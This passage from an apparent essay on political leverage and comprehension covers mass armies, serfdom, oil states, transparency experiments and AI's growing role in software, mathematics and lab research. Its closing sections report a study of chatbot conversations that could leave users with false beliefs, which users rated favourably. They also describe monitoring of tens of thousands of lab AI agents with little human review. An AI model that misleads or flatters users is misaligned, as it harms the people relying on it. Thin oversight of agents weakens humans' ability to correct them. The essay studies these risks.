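States have not always needed so many people to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to find most of its food along the way, and one with a million men would soon have starved. Commanders first made significant use of railways in the Italian campaign of 1859. After that year, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher, a large increase compared with the nineteenth-century average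 of 1.7%.

Around 1970, missiles and guided bombs began to let armies hit distant targets precisely, and the share of people in uniform fell back to roughly what it had been before 1859. The evidence for this decline depends on a small number of wars. Onorato and colleagues found no jump like the one after 1859 following the French Revolution of 1789, which many writers credit with inventing the citizen army. They conclude that new technology did more than new ideas to make mass armies possible.

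If governments give the vote to people they need as soldiers, voting rights should follow conscription fairly closely. The table shows when conscription became universal, so that rich men could no longer buy their way out, and when people gained the vote in national elections. The conscription dates come from Onorato and colleagues.

| | Universal conscription | Votes for all or nearly all men | Votes for women |
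|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 | 1918 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 1918 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 1945 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 | 1944 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 1945 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 1918 (over 30), 1928 |

Britain and Italy fit the theory well. Italy's 1912 law let men vote at 21 if they could read or had served in the armed forces, and at 30 otherwise. But Prussia, Austria, Japan and Russia conscripted men for about forty to fifty years before letting them all vote, and in France the vote came more than half a century before conscription.

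Conscripts have little leverage when refusing means risking prison or a firing squad, but they have much more when many refuse together. In early 1917 soldiers in the Russian capital joined the crowds they had orders to shoot, and the tsar fell within days. German sailors mutinied in November 1918, and within weeks a new government had given women the vote and ended the unequal voting system for Prussia's parliament. In Russia the new voting rights achieved very little. The Bolsheviks lost the election of late 1917, but they had more armed men than their opponents and closed the elected assembly after one day.

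Women's suffrage is a harder test of the military theory. Women could vote in New Zealand from 1893 and in Finland from 1906, although neither country had asked them to fight. In 1918 Britain's Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test, which left out many of the younger women who had worked in munitions factories. Frenchwomen did similar war work, but the French Senate blocked women's suffrage in 1922, and they didn't get the vote until 1944. Swiss men had served in the army and voted since 1848, while Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

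So people could gain the vote without being soldiers. Every one of these countries did need women's work, paid and unpaid, as a defender of the leverage view could point out. But New Zealand probably didn't need women so much more than Switzerland did that this explains why its women got the vote 78 years earlier. Campaigns and men's opinions explain more of the difference. New Zealand's suffragists collected almost 32,000 signatures in 1893 and persuaded an all-male parliament, whereas most Swiss men voted against women's suffrage as late as 1959.

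The military theory fits the history of taxes on the rich better than it fits the history of voting rights. In separate research on inheritance taxes since 1816, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war led governments to tax large inheritances heavily, and little evidence that wider voting rights did. Campaigners argued that if the poor had to give their sons, the rich should at least give their money. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Wars are expensive, so some taxes would have risen anyway, but governments could have put more of the burden on ordinary people.

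In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Two years later it needed fewer soldiers and ended the draft, but 18-year-olds still have the vote. The top rate of income tax, by contrast, fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. The tax cuts had other causes too, but the contrast suggests that governments find it much harder to take back a vote than a favourable tax. Employers still wanted young people's work, though, so this doesn't show that the vote would survive if young people were no longer needed for anything.

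### When workers became scarce

Between 1346 and 1353, the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Landowners had too few people to work their fields, so each surviving labourer mattered more to them. In Western Europe, wages rose and there was a decline in serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and forced them to work for him. In 1351 England's Parliament passed a law to hold wages at their old level, but employers who needed workers often paid more. In much of Eastern Europe, however, lords tightened serfdom over the following three centuries.

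The economist Evsey Domar offered an explanation for the East in 1970. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free peasants can farm for themselves or demand almost everything they produce. That would leave landowners who don't work with nearly nothing, so they have a strong reason to use force. But this argument seems to predict that serfdom would harden in the West too. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that plague had killed comparable shares of people in both regions, so a shortage of workers couldn't by itself explain the different results. He thought the outcome depended on how well lords and peasants had organised. Many western villages had long experience of defending their common rights against lords, while eastern villages had less.

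Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, fit both outcomes into one model. An employer decides how much to spend on what they call "guns", which covers anything that makes it costly for a worker to refuse, such as guards, friendly courts or confiscated identity papers. A worker who refuses gets

*ū* − *g*,

where *ū* is what he could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do to him before he escapes. The employer pays for good results, and guns let him pay less each time, because the worker has a worse alternative. Guns are therefore worth most to an employer who wants a lot of effort and would otherwise have to pay for it often.

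A shortage of workers has two opposite effects on this calculation. It raises the price of what each worker produces, so his effort is worth more and the employer has more reason to use force. It also improves what the worker could get elsewhere, which makes him more expensive to motivate. The employer therefore settles for less effort, and guns save the employer less. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, that depends on whether nearby towns will take in a runaway.

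| | Value of what a worker can produce | Worker's fallback (*ū*) | Difference | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 20 | 80 | – |
| After it, with towns open to runaways | 115 | 50 | 65 | Falls |
| After it, with towns closed to runaways | 115 | 25 | 90 | Rises |

In this model, being more valuable can make workers worse off. A more productive employer uses more force, and a worker who becomes better at his present job gives his employer more reason to coerce him. He would do better to learn a skill he could use elsewhere. In the Nash bargain, by contrast, the free worker got half of any increase in what she and her firm produced together.

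Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested the theory in Estonia, where plague struck in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. The last outbreak killed more than half the population, but deaths varied greatly between estates. Raster collected thousands of records of the work serfs owed and found that lords demanded more work where more people had died, especially where serfs had few alternatives. A small German-speaking elite owned most of the land, controlled entry to the towns and helped each other recover runaways. Wars accompanied all three plagues and could also have affected serfdom, though comparing estates within one small territory reduces this problem.

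The same lords abolished serfdom in 1816–19. Peasants could now legally own land, and could move within the region if they registered with the police. But few had money to buy land, they had nowhere better to go, and lords could still demand labour from them for at least another thirty years. By most accounts, their living standards fell in the decades after abolition.

### What being needed is worth

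English labourers and Estonian serfs both became more valuable when their neighbours died, which gave workers and landowners more to fight over. The labourers gained because they could move to other employers, while the serfs lost because the landowners had agreed to send back any who left.

Modern oil states also need people who gain little from being needed. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population, and the country could not function without them. They can't vote or form unions, and the government can deport and replace anyone who causes trouble. Qatari citizens do much less of the essential work, yet the state gives them free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. Citizenship protects Qataris' welfare better than usefulness protects the migrants', although it gives citizens little control over the government.

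Iran's oil workers had more success because they could stop work together. The Shah had spent much of the country's oil wealth on his army, but in autumn 1978 the workers went on strike and cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million. The Shah left the country in January, and the army declared itself neutral a few weeks later. Even a rentier state could not do without oil production, and a fairly small group had been able to cut most of it. But the strikers did not get to choose what replaced the Shah, and the new Islamic government soon broke up the councils that workers had formed to run their workplaces.

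### No state has yet managed without people

Every government discussed here still depended on some people. The Shah needed oil workers and soldiers, Norway needs taxpayers, and Estonia's lords needed serfs so badly that they used force to keep them. A government that could get income, workers and soldiers from AI would depend on people less than any of these did, so even the best of these studies provide evidence only about smaller changes in dependence.

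AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace people like those who defeated the Shah. But it could also be better, because nobody has a reason to force people to do work he doesn't need. The kind of coercion that Domar described would therefore probably disappear, and people would be more likely to suffer neglect, or removal from land that someone else wanted.

The oil evidence better supports the claim that independent income prevents people from gaining a voice than the claim that it takes away a voice they already have. That matters because many of the countries adopting AI fastest have held free elections for generations. AI profits also go to private companies first, as most oil profits did before the 1970s, and in that period oil made no visible difference to democracy. But the foreign oil companies of that time mostly answered to governments and shareholders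 elsewhere, while AI companies can spend their profits on influence at home.

The estimated effects of oil are also modest. The effects of AI might stay modest too as it takes over more of the work, or they might grow sharply once a government no longer needs even a loyal minority. A ruler who depends on a tenth of the population has to keep that tenth satisfied, and its members may have relatives and neighbours among the rest. There is no historical case from which to estimate what a ruler who depends on no one would do.

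## Does giving people information restore their control?

Randomised information campaigns test comprehension more directly than plagues and oil booms, which changed much besides how much rulers needed ordinary people. Researchers randomly choose some villages, tell people there how well their clinic, road project or mayor is doing, and later compare them with villages that were told nothing. The informed villagers should know more but have much the same work, money and votes as before. If control depends on comprehension, they should gain some influence over the clinic or the mayor. If it depends on leverage, they should gain little unless they already had leverage.

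Most information campaigns don't test the effect of information alone, because they also bring people together in meetings. Villagers learn there that their neighbours know the same facts, and they may agree on a response. Citizens in Weingast's model needed such agreement before they could resist a ruler. A campaign might therefore succeed partly because it gave villagers more bargaining power.

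### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reported the result that made many people optimistic about such campaigns. The trial covered 50 rural communities in Uganda. In half of them, local organisations held two rounds of meetings that encouraged people to monitor their government clinic. A year later, people in those communities were monitoring their clinics more closely, and the staff seemed to be working harder. More people used the clinics, and about a third fewer young children died.

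Ten years after that trial began, a second team tried to copy it as closely as possible on a larger scale. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, compared 187 health centres and followed 7,288 nearby households. Each community in the campaign received a report card that compared its health centre with the district average, with pictures for people who could not read. About 100 people came to a typical meeting and drew up a plan. The health centre's staff made their own plan, the two sides met to agree on a joint one, and organisers returned every six months to check progress.

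Twenty months after the campaign began, Raffler and colleagues found no sign that people were monitoring their clinics more or putting more pressure on the staff. People did not use the clinics more, and child deaths did not fall. The quality of care and patients' satisfaction did improve, but by less than 0.08 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. The clearest gain was that clinics in the campaign were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, perhaps because staff ordered them on time or stole fewer to sell.

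The villagers had no obvious way to punish a bad nurse. They couldn't dismiss her or cut her pay, and the local councillors who were supposed to supervise clinics typically won their seats by huge margins. Raffler and colleagues suggest that information may work only where citizens have "actual leverage" over the people they are monitoring. Health officials could punish staff, and where they came to the meetings, care improved nearly twice as much. But the researchers had not randomly assigned officials to meetings or planned this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

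The report card also could not help villagers understand why a clinic performed badly. The nurse might be lazy, or the government might not have sent drugs or paid her. The card showed only how the clinic compared with others, so the nurse could always blame the government. Even villagers with the power to punish her would have had trouble deciding when to do so.

Raffler and colleagues compared six trials of similar health campaigns and found that the starting conditions mattered, which may explain why the earlier trial did so much better.

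| Trial | Child deaths per 1,000 births beforehand | More pressure from citizens? | More use of clinics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No |

People used clinics more in the three places where the most children had been dying. Only the first Ugandan trial found more pressure on staff. In Sierra Leone child deaths fell without any extra pressure, which suggests that the campaign helped mainly by getting sick children to a clinic. That is a valuable use of information, but it improved families' welfare rather than their control, because parents learned to make better use of a service they had no more power to change than before.

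### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compares official auditors with ordinary residents as monitors in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. To find out how much officials stole, Olken's team dug samples out of the finished roads, priced the materials with local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received. On average, 24% of what officials claimed to have spent was missing.

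Before building began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The warning cut the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public.

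In other villages, he tried to strengthen residents' supervision of officials. Organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending. These meetings usually attracted only 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite, in villages with about 2,500 adults. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and organisers summarised the answers at the meeting. People talked about corruption a little more openly, but neither measure noticeably reduced the total amount missing.

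This result doesn't fit well with the idea that information restores control whenever people can impose a sanction. The villagers could impose one, because officials could not collect the second and third instalments of the money until a village meeting had approved their accounts. Olken found that the invitations reduced the theft of wages but had no effect on the theft of materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the spending. He thinks people's incentives explain the difference. A labourer who complains about missing wages may get them back, while one who complains about missing gravel takes all the risk but shares the benefit of a better road with everyone else.

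Understanding may have mattered too. A labourer knows what she was paid, but Olken had to send engineers to dig up the road to find out how much gravel was in it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The comment forms did reduce theft when schools handed them out. But when the village government helped distribute them, local leaders could steer them towards their supporters. The forms were useful only when the people they might embarrass didn't choose who filled them in.

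Even the audits had limited effect. Auditors mostly found faulty paperwork rather than proof of theft, and nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in the villages they were certain to visit. Officials in those villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, perhaps to make up for what they could no longer steal.

### What voters do with bad news

Elections give ordinary people a much clearer way to punish poor performance than a clinic meeting does. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports six completed trials of whether information helps voters do this, held in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The research teams agreed on common methods and planned to pool their results. Before an election, they told randomly chosen voters how well the politicians in office had performed. On average, this changed neither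 how people voted nor whether they turned out.

Yet a few years earlier, information had changed how Brazilians voted. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited their use of federal money and published the findings. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with those whose audits came out afterwards. Where auditors had reported two corrupt acts, publishing the report before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station, where publicity also helped honest mayors.

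One of the six pooled trials was also in Brazil and used auditors' findings. Voters received leaflets about their mayor's accounts, but they did not punish mayors whose accounts the auditors had rejected. The information came from a similar source, and voters had the same power to vote the mayor out. One possible explanation for the different result is that a radio broadcast, unlike a leaflet through the door, lets listeners assume that their neighbours have heard the news too, and lets opponents and journalists keep repeating it. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's point about common knowledge, but the lottery did not decide which towns had radio stations, and those towns may have differed in other ways.

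How close the race is may also matter. Raffler and colleagues cite a trial by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch (2018), who gave Ugandan voters information about their politicians' performance. The politicians worked harder in anticipation of what voters might do, but only in competitive constituencies, where losing a few votes might unseat them. A politician who expects to win by 50 points can ignore the same information.

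### Taxes, windfalls and the willingness to act

Only one of these experiments varied both what people knew and where the government's money came from. Laura Paler (2013) ran it with a public awareness campaign in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java, and described it in *Keeping the Public Purse*. When describing the district's budget, the campaign stressed to some participants the taxes they would pay, and to others windfall income that cost them nothing. Paler also varied how much participants learned about how the government spent the money.

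People who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent. More information about spending seemed to narrow this difference, because people then also cared about the misuse of windfall money.

Paler changed how people thought about the money, but not how much the government depended on them. The taxpayers in her experiment therefore can't stand in for people whom the government needs, and the experiment doesn't test comprehension against leverage. Both groups lived in the same district under the same officials, and could have harmed those officials about equally. She measured participants' attitudes and whether they took fairly small political steps, but not whether the government spent the money any better afterwards.

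Her experiment is therefore about motivation. It supports the rentier-state argument's claim that people watch a government more closely when they are paying for it. It also offers some hope that good information about spending can partly replace a taxpayer's anger. Residents in version B of the benefits office, who pay no tax on wages, might still care how the city spends its income from AI companies. Paler's design could not show whether the city would have to listen to them.

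### What Canada told visa applicants

Governments have started publishing information about their algorithms too, though usually without a lottery to measure what difference it makes. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software can find some straightforward applicants eligible on its own, but only an officer can refuse anyone. The department has published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, along with a review by the National Research Council.

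*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The reviewers had praised the software for using a decision tree, a model whose steps people can follow. When they suggested trying more complicated models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. This was a success by the standards of most arguments about opaque AI.

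Applicants were still guessing. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, and an officer found his assets insufficient. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or pooled their waiting times because they did not trust the official estimate. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once asked whether to reapply immediately or wait until the next year. The official assessment had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

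The documents explained how the department had built and checked its software, but applicants wanted to know how much money was enough. A clear answer would have helped the traveller with his next application, but it would have given him no say in where the department set the threshold. Most applicants live abroad and can't vote in Canada, and the department loses very little when one of them gives up. Relatives in Canada may have more influence if they can vote.

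The evidence from Reddit is limited because its users are not typical applicants and only about 5% of the posts dealt with this kind of visa. Officers made every refusal, so people might have been just as confused before the department bought any software. Das and colleagues did not test whether applicants who read the published documents understood the process better. They do point out that applicants who rely on guesswork may present or even misrepresent their circumstances to fit a rumour, which gives officers more to check and delays everyone else.

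### Registers and appeals

Several cities now publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city whose register describes 18 systems in use. One helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Its entry lists the data sources, the laws it applies and how to complain, far more than Ramel could find out about Trelleborg's software without going to court.

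It is less clear who uses this information. Rotterdam's official auditors examined the city's register and concluded that nobody knew whom it was for. Earlier research reviewed by de Troya and colleagues found that registers either disclosed too little to be useful or were too technical for most citizens. The registers had a more definite effect inside government, because officials must find out what software they are running and what could go wrong before they can fill in an entry.

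de Troya and colleagues then asked eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map the welfare system together. An ombudsman investigates residents' complaints against the city. The group's contributions exposed dangers that the register alone did not show, including that claimants might be unable to challenge a wrong decision. Eight people are a very small sample, and none took part as a claimant. But an ombudsman can make good use of a technical document that a claimant would never open, because the city has to cooperate with his investigation. Like the airline passenger, the claimant may be safe if somebody else understands the system and has the power to act.

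A person affected by a decision could also appeal it herself. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined 65 responses to Australia's proposed principles for ethical AI, which included a right to challenge algorithmic decisions. The respondents disagreed about what this right involves but mostly saw it as a way to protect individuals. Lyons, Velloso and Miller argue that, besides an explanation, people need somewhere to take their objection and a process for reviewing it. Government agencies have sometimes failed to tell people that a decision had been made or how to appeal it. The cost and time of going to court also deter many people, even when the law is on their side.

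A formal right to object may achieve little. Lyons and colleagues also discuss a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed when a platform removed their content or took other action against them. Many said they had received no instructions or that nobody had answered.

Some researchers have built tools that explain a decision by listing what an applicant could change to get a better one, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan. This assumes that the original decision was correct. An appeal can fix a mistake, such as a lender counting someone else's debts. But a claimant who wins every appeal against the benefits office may still have no influence over how much it pays, unless a court or an elected council uses her case to change the rule for everyone.

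### Too little leverage, or too little information?

Information had its clearest effects when it reached someone who could already punish officials. Indonesian officials stole less when auditors were coming, and Brazilian mayors lost votes when the radio reported their corruption. In Becker's model, a higher chance of detection deters abuse only if a penalty follows. These results fit the joint view best. The leverage view alone does not easily explain the Indonesian result, because a warning about audits cut theft although the villagers gained no new power. The second Ugandan trial is even harder to explain with the comprehension view.

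But having a sanction available was often not enough. The voters in the six pooled trials could have removed their politicians, and the Indonesian villagers could have refused to approve the accounts. People may have had other reasons for supporting a politician, or doubted that others would join them.

Another possible explanation for the failures is that the information was too weak or came too late. Eight months after the meetings in the second Ugandan trial, fewer than a fifth of households in the campaign villages had heard of them. Tests also showed no improvement in people's knowledge of their rights and responsibilities as patients. A campaign that doesn't teach people anything can't show that knowledge is useless. Leaflets that arrive shortly before an election may likewise do little to sway people who have been loyal to a party for years.

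This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain everything. The meetings in the first Ugandan trial drew about 150 people from areas of about 2,500 households, so they also reached only a small minority directly. Raffler and colleagues think that 100 informed people should have been enough to put pressure on a clinic, if they had wanted to and known how. In Indonesia, the invitations clearly brought more people to meetings but had no effect on the theft of materials.

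A stronger test would vary leverage as well as information. Researchers could give some villages a report card, some the power to withhold part of the clinic's budget, some both and some neither. If the report card helped only the villages that could also withhold funds, that would strongly support the joint view. If it helped equally everywhere, leverage would look less important. Researchers would also have to check that people had read and understood the card.

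### From a village clinic to an AI-run office

Village experiments probably understate how much an explanation can help people in an AI-run institution. Ugandan patients already knew whether the nurse turned up and whether the clinic had medicine, so a report card added fairly little to what they knew. A claimant who has never heard of a benefit she is owed has far more to learn. AI assistants could also update people daily on their own cases, whereas the campaign organisers returned twice a year with information about the average patient.

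The experiments may also overstate how much information helps, because none of them took away the leverage people already had. Villagers still grew food, paid taxes and in most places voted in elections that politicians needed to win. The Indonesian auditors worked for a government that wanted its roads built. If an AI-run government lost interest in its residents, it could stop sending auditors, and better-informed residents would have to find someone else with the power to act on what they knew.

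## Which loss is arriving first as AI takes over work

In workplaces that have handed much of their work to AI, people's understanding of that work seems to be falling faster than their bargaining power. Software engineers review a shrinking share of the code their companies use, but most of them still have jobs. The clearest sign of lost bargaining power so far is that employers have become slower to hire people in their early twenties. Nobody has measured either loss directly, so the comparison relies on rough substitutes such as code reviews and payrolls.

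### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for checking before they go into the product. The monthly average per developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI's work. Some of the increase had other causes, and the paper's main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

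The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automatic review.

| Share of changes that got | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

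The total number of changes roughly tripled, so people were commenting on more of them than before, perhaps two-thirds more. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, to nearly the company's previous total.

The extra code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Engineers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. These checks catch mistakes that someone notices quickly, but they miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code so tangled that next year's engineers can't safely change it. The comprehension view is strongest for slow harms like these. Bug fixes also grew faster than output as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

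Review is an imperfect measure of understanding, because someone who approves a change without comment may have read every line. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they weren't much faster.

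The software company is also an extreme case, because it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Volunteer-run and other open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI's help were closed without explicit review. But people who review AI's code don't always approve it without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

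### Proofs that a computer has checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the results. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported.

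About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean can accept a theorem without following the argument. She still has to understand the theorem's statement and check that the Lean version matches it. Lean doesn't check whether the result is new or important. She may also never learn why the theorem is true, and knowing why often helps mathematicians solve the next problem.

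People can verify a result without understanding how anyone reached it, provided they can say exactly what counts as success. Even the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model could check such a result. A city council could ask for proof that its benefits software never pays less than the legal minimum, and rely on that proof without reading the code. It would find it much harder to define "treats claimants decently" in a form that a computer could check.

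When OpenAI published ten results in August, its staff took responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for their correctness, although the model had generated the arguments. This was reasonable because they had helped to put the proofs into the proof checker Lean. More than half of the main results in the October release have not been checked this way, and OpenAI admits that some of them may contain problems.

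Unlike engineers who stop reading their own company's code, mathematicians haven't lost any understanding they used to have, and they may well know more than they did in September. But the amount of mathematics that no person has worked through has grown. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding major AI-produced results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Still, people will catch up only if they can study the results faster than AI produces new ones.

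### Advice that people liked and might regret

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of situational disempowerment by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers used a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to anyone. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions.

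Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, which makes harm more likely. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send word for word. A few people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

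In conversations where users left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did after a conversation ended. They also didn't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment if people could manage just as well without it, such as navigating by the stars when they have satellite navigation. So the study can't show whether people are becoming less able to understand the institutions that govern them.

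Its most useful finding here is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Customers have some leverage over a chatbot company, which wants to keep them and may train its models on their ratings. But as the joint view would predict, customers who can't tell when advice is misleading may use that leverage to get more of it.

### Fewer first jobs

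The best evidence on bargaining power comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025 this gap was 15%.

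Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

AI may not be the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that higher interest rates better explain an earlier version of these figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of it appeared before ChatGPT's release, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

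Even if AI caused all of it, the loss of leverage would still be limited. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners and kept the workers they had, much as New York's newspapers did with printers after 1974, and base pay hardly changed. Experienced workers might even gain leverage for a while, because a company that trains no beginners will have trouble replacing them.

Beginners who aren't hired lose bargaining power, and they also don't learn how the work is done. A fall in hiring now could therefore lead to a loss of understanding later, because in ten years there may be fewer people able to check what AI is doing.

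### The people who build the systems

Staff at AI laboratories understand AI systems better than almost anyone else, and they have bargaining power because their employers still need them. If even they can't influence how AI develops, other people have little reason to be confident that they can.

More than 1,100 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged the industry to slow down. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the summer's hacking incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure had increased public anxiety about AI.

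Laboratory staff have influence because they can withhold work that a laboratory needs to keep up with its rivals, and because they can tell outsiders what they know. Coxon's resignation can't have slowed Anthropic's research much, since he was one employee among many. He mattered because outsiders thought he knew what he was talking about. Defenders of the leverage view could reply that his knowledge counted only because Anthropic needs things from those outsiders, such as investment in the public share sale it was preparing.

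Automation could weaken both understanding and bargaining power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, based on company records such as staff messages. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely without people.

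Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work in this way without understanding it. So the rise to 26% could mean that Anthropic needs its staff less, that they understand less of what they approve, or both. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, one of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of their activity for more automatic checks, and then passes about 50 to people.

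For now, AI may be making each researcher harder to do without. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive.

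METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. Respondents to its earlier survey (METR, 2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and METR's own staff, who knew how often people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. But even a much smaller gain would have the same effect as the analyst's laptop in the Nash example. The company would lose more than before if a researcher walked out, unless her colleagues could take over her agents.

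Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So secrecy, as well as the difficulty of the subject, limits what the public can understand.

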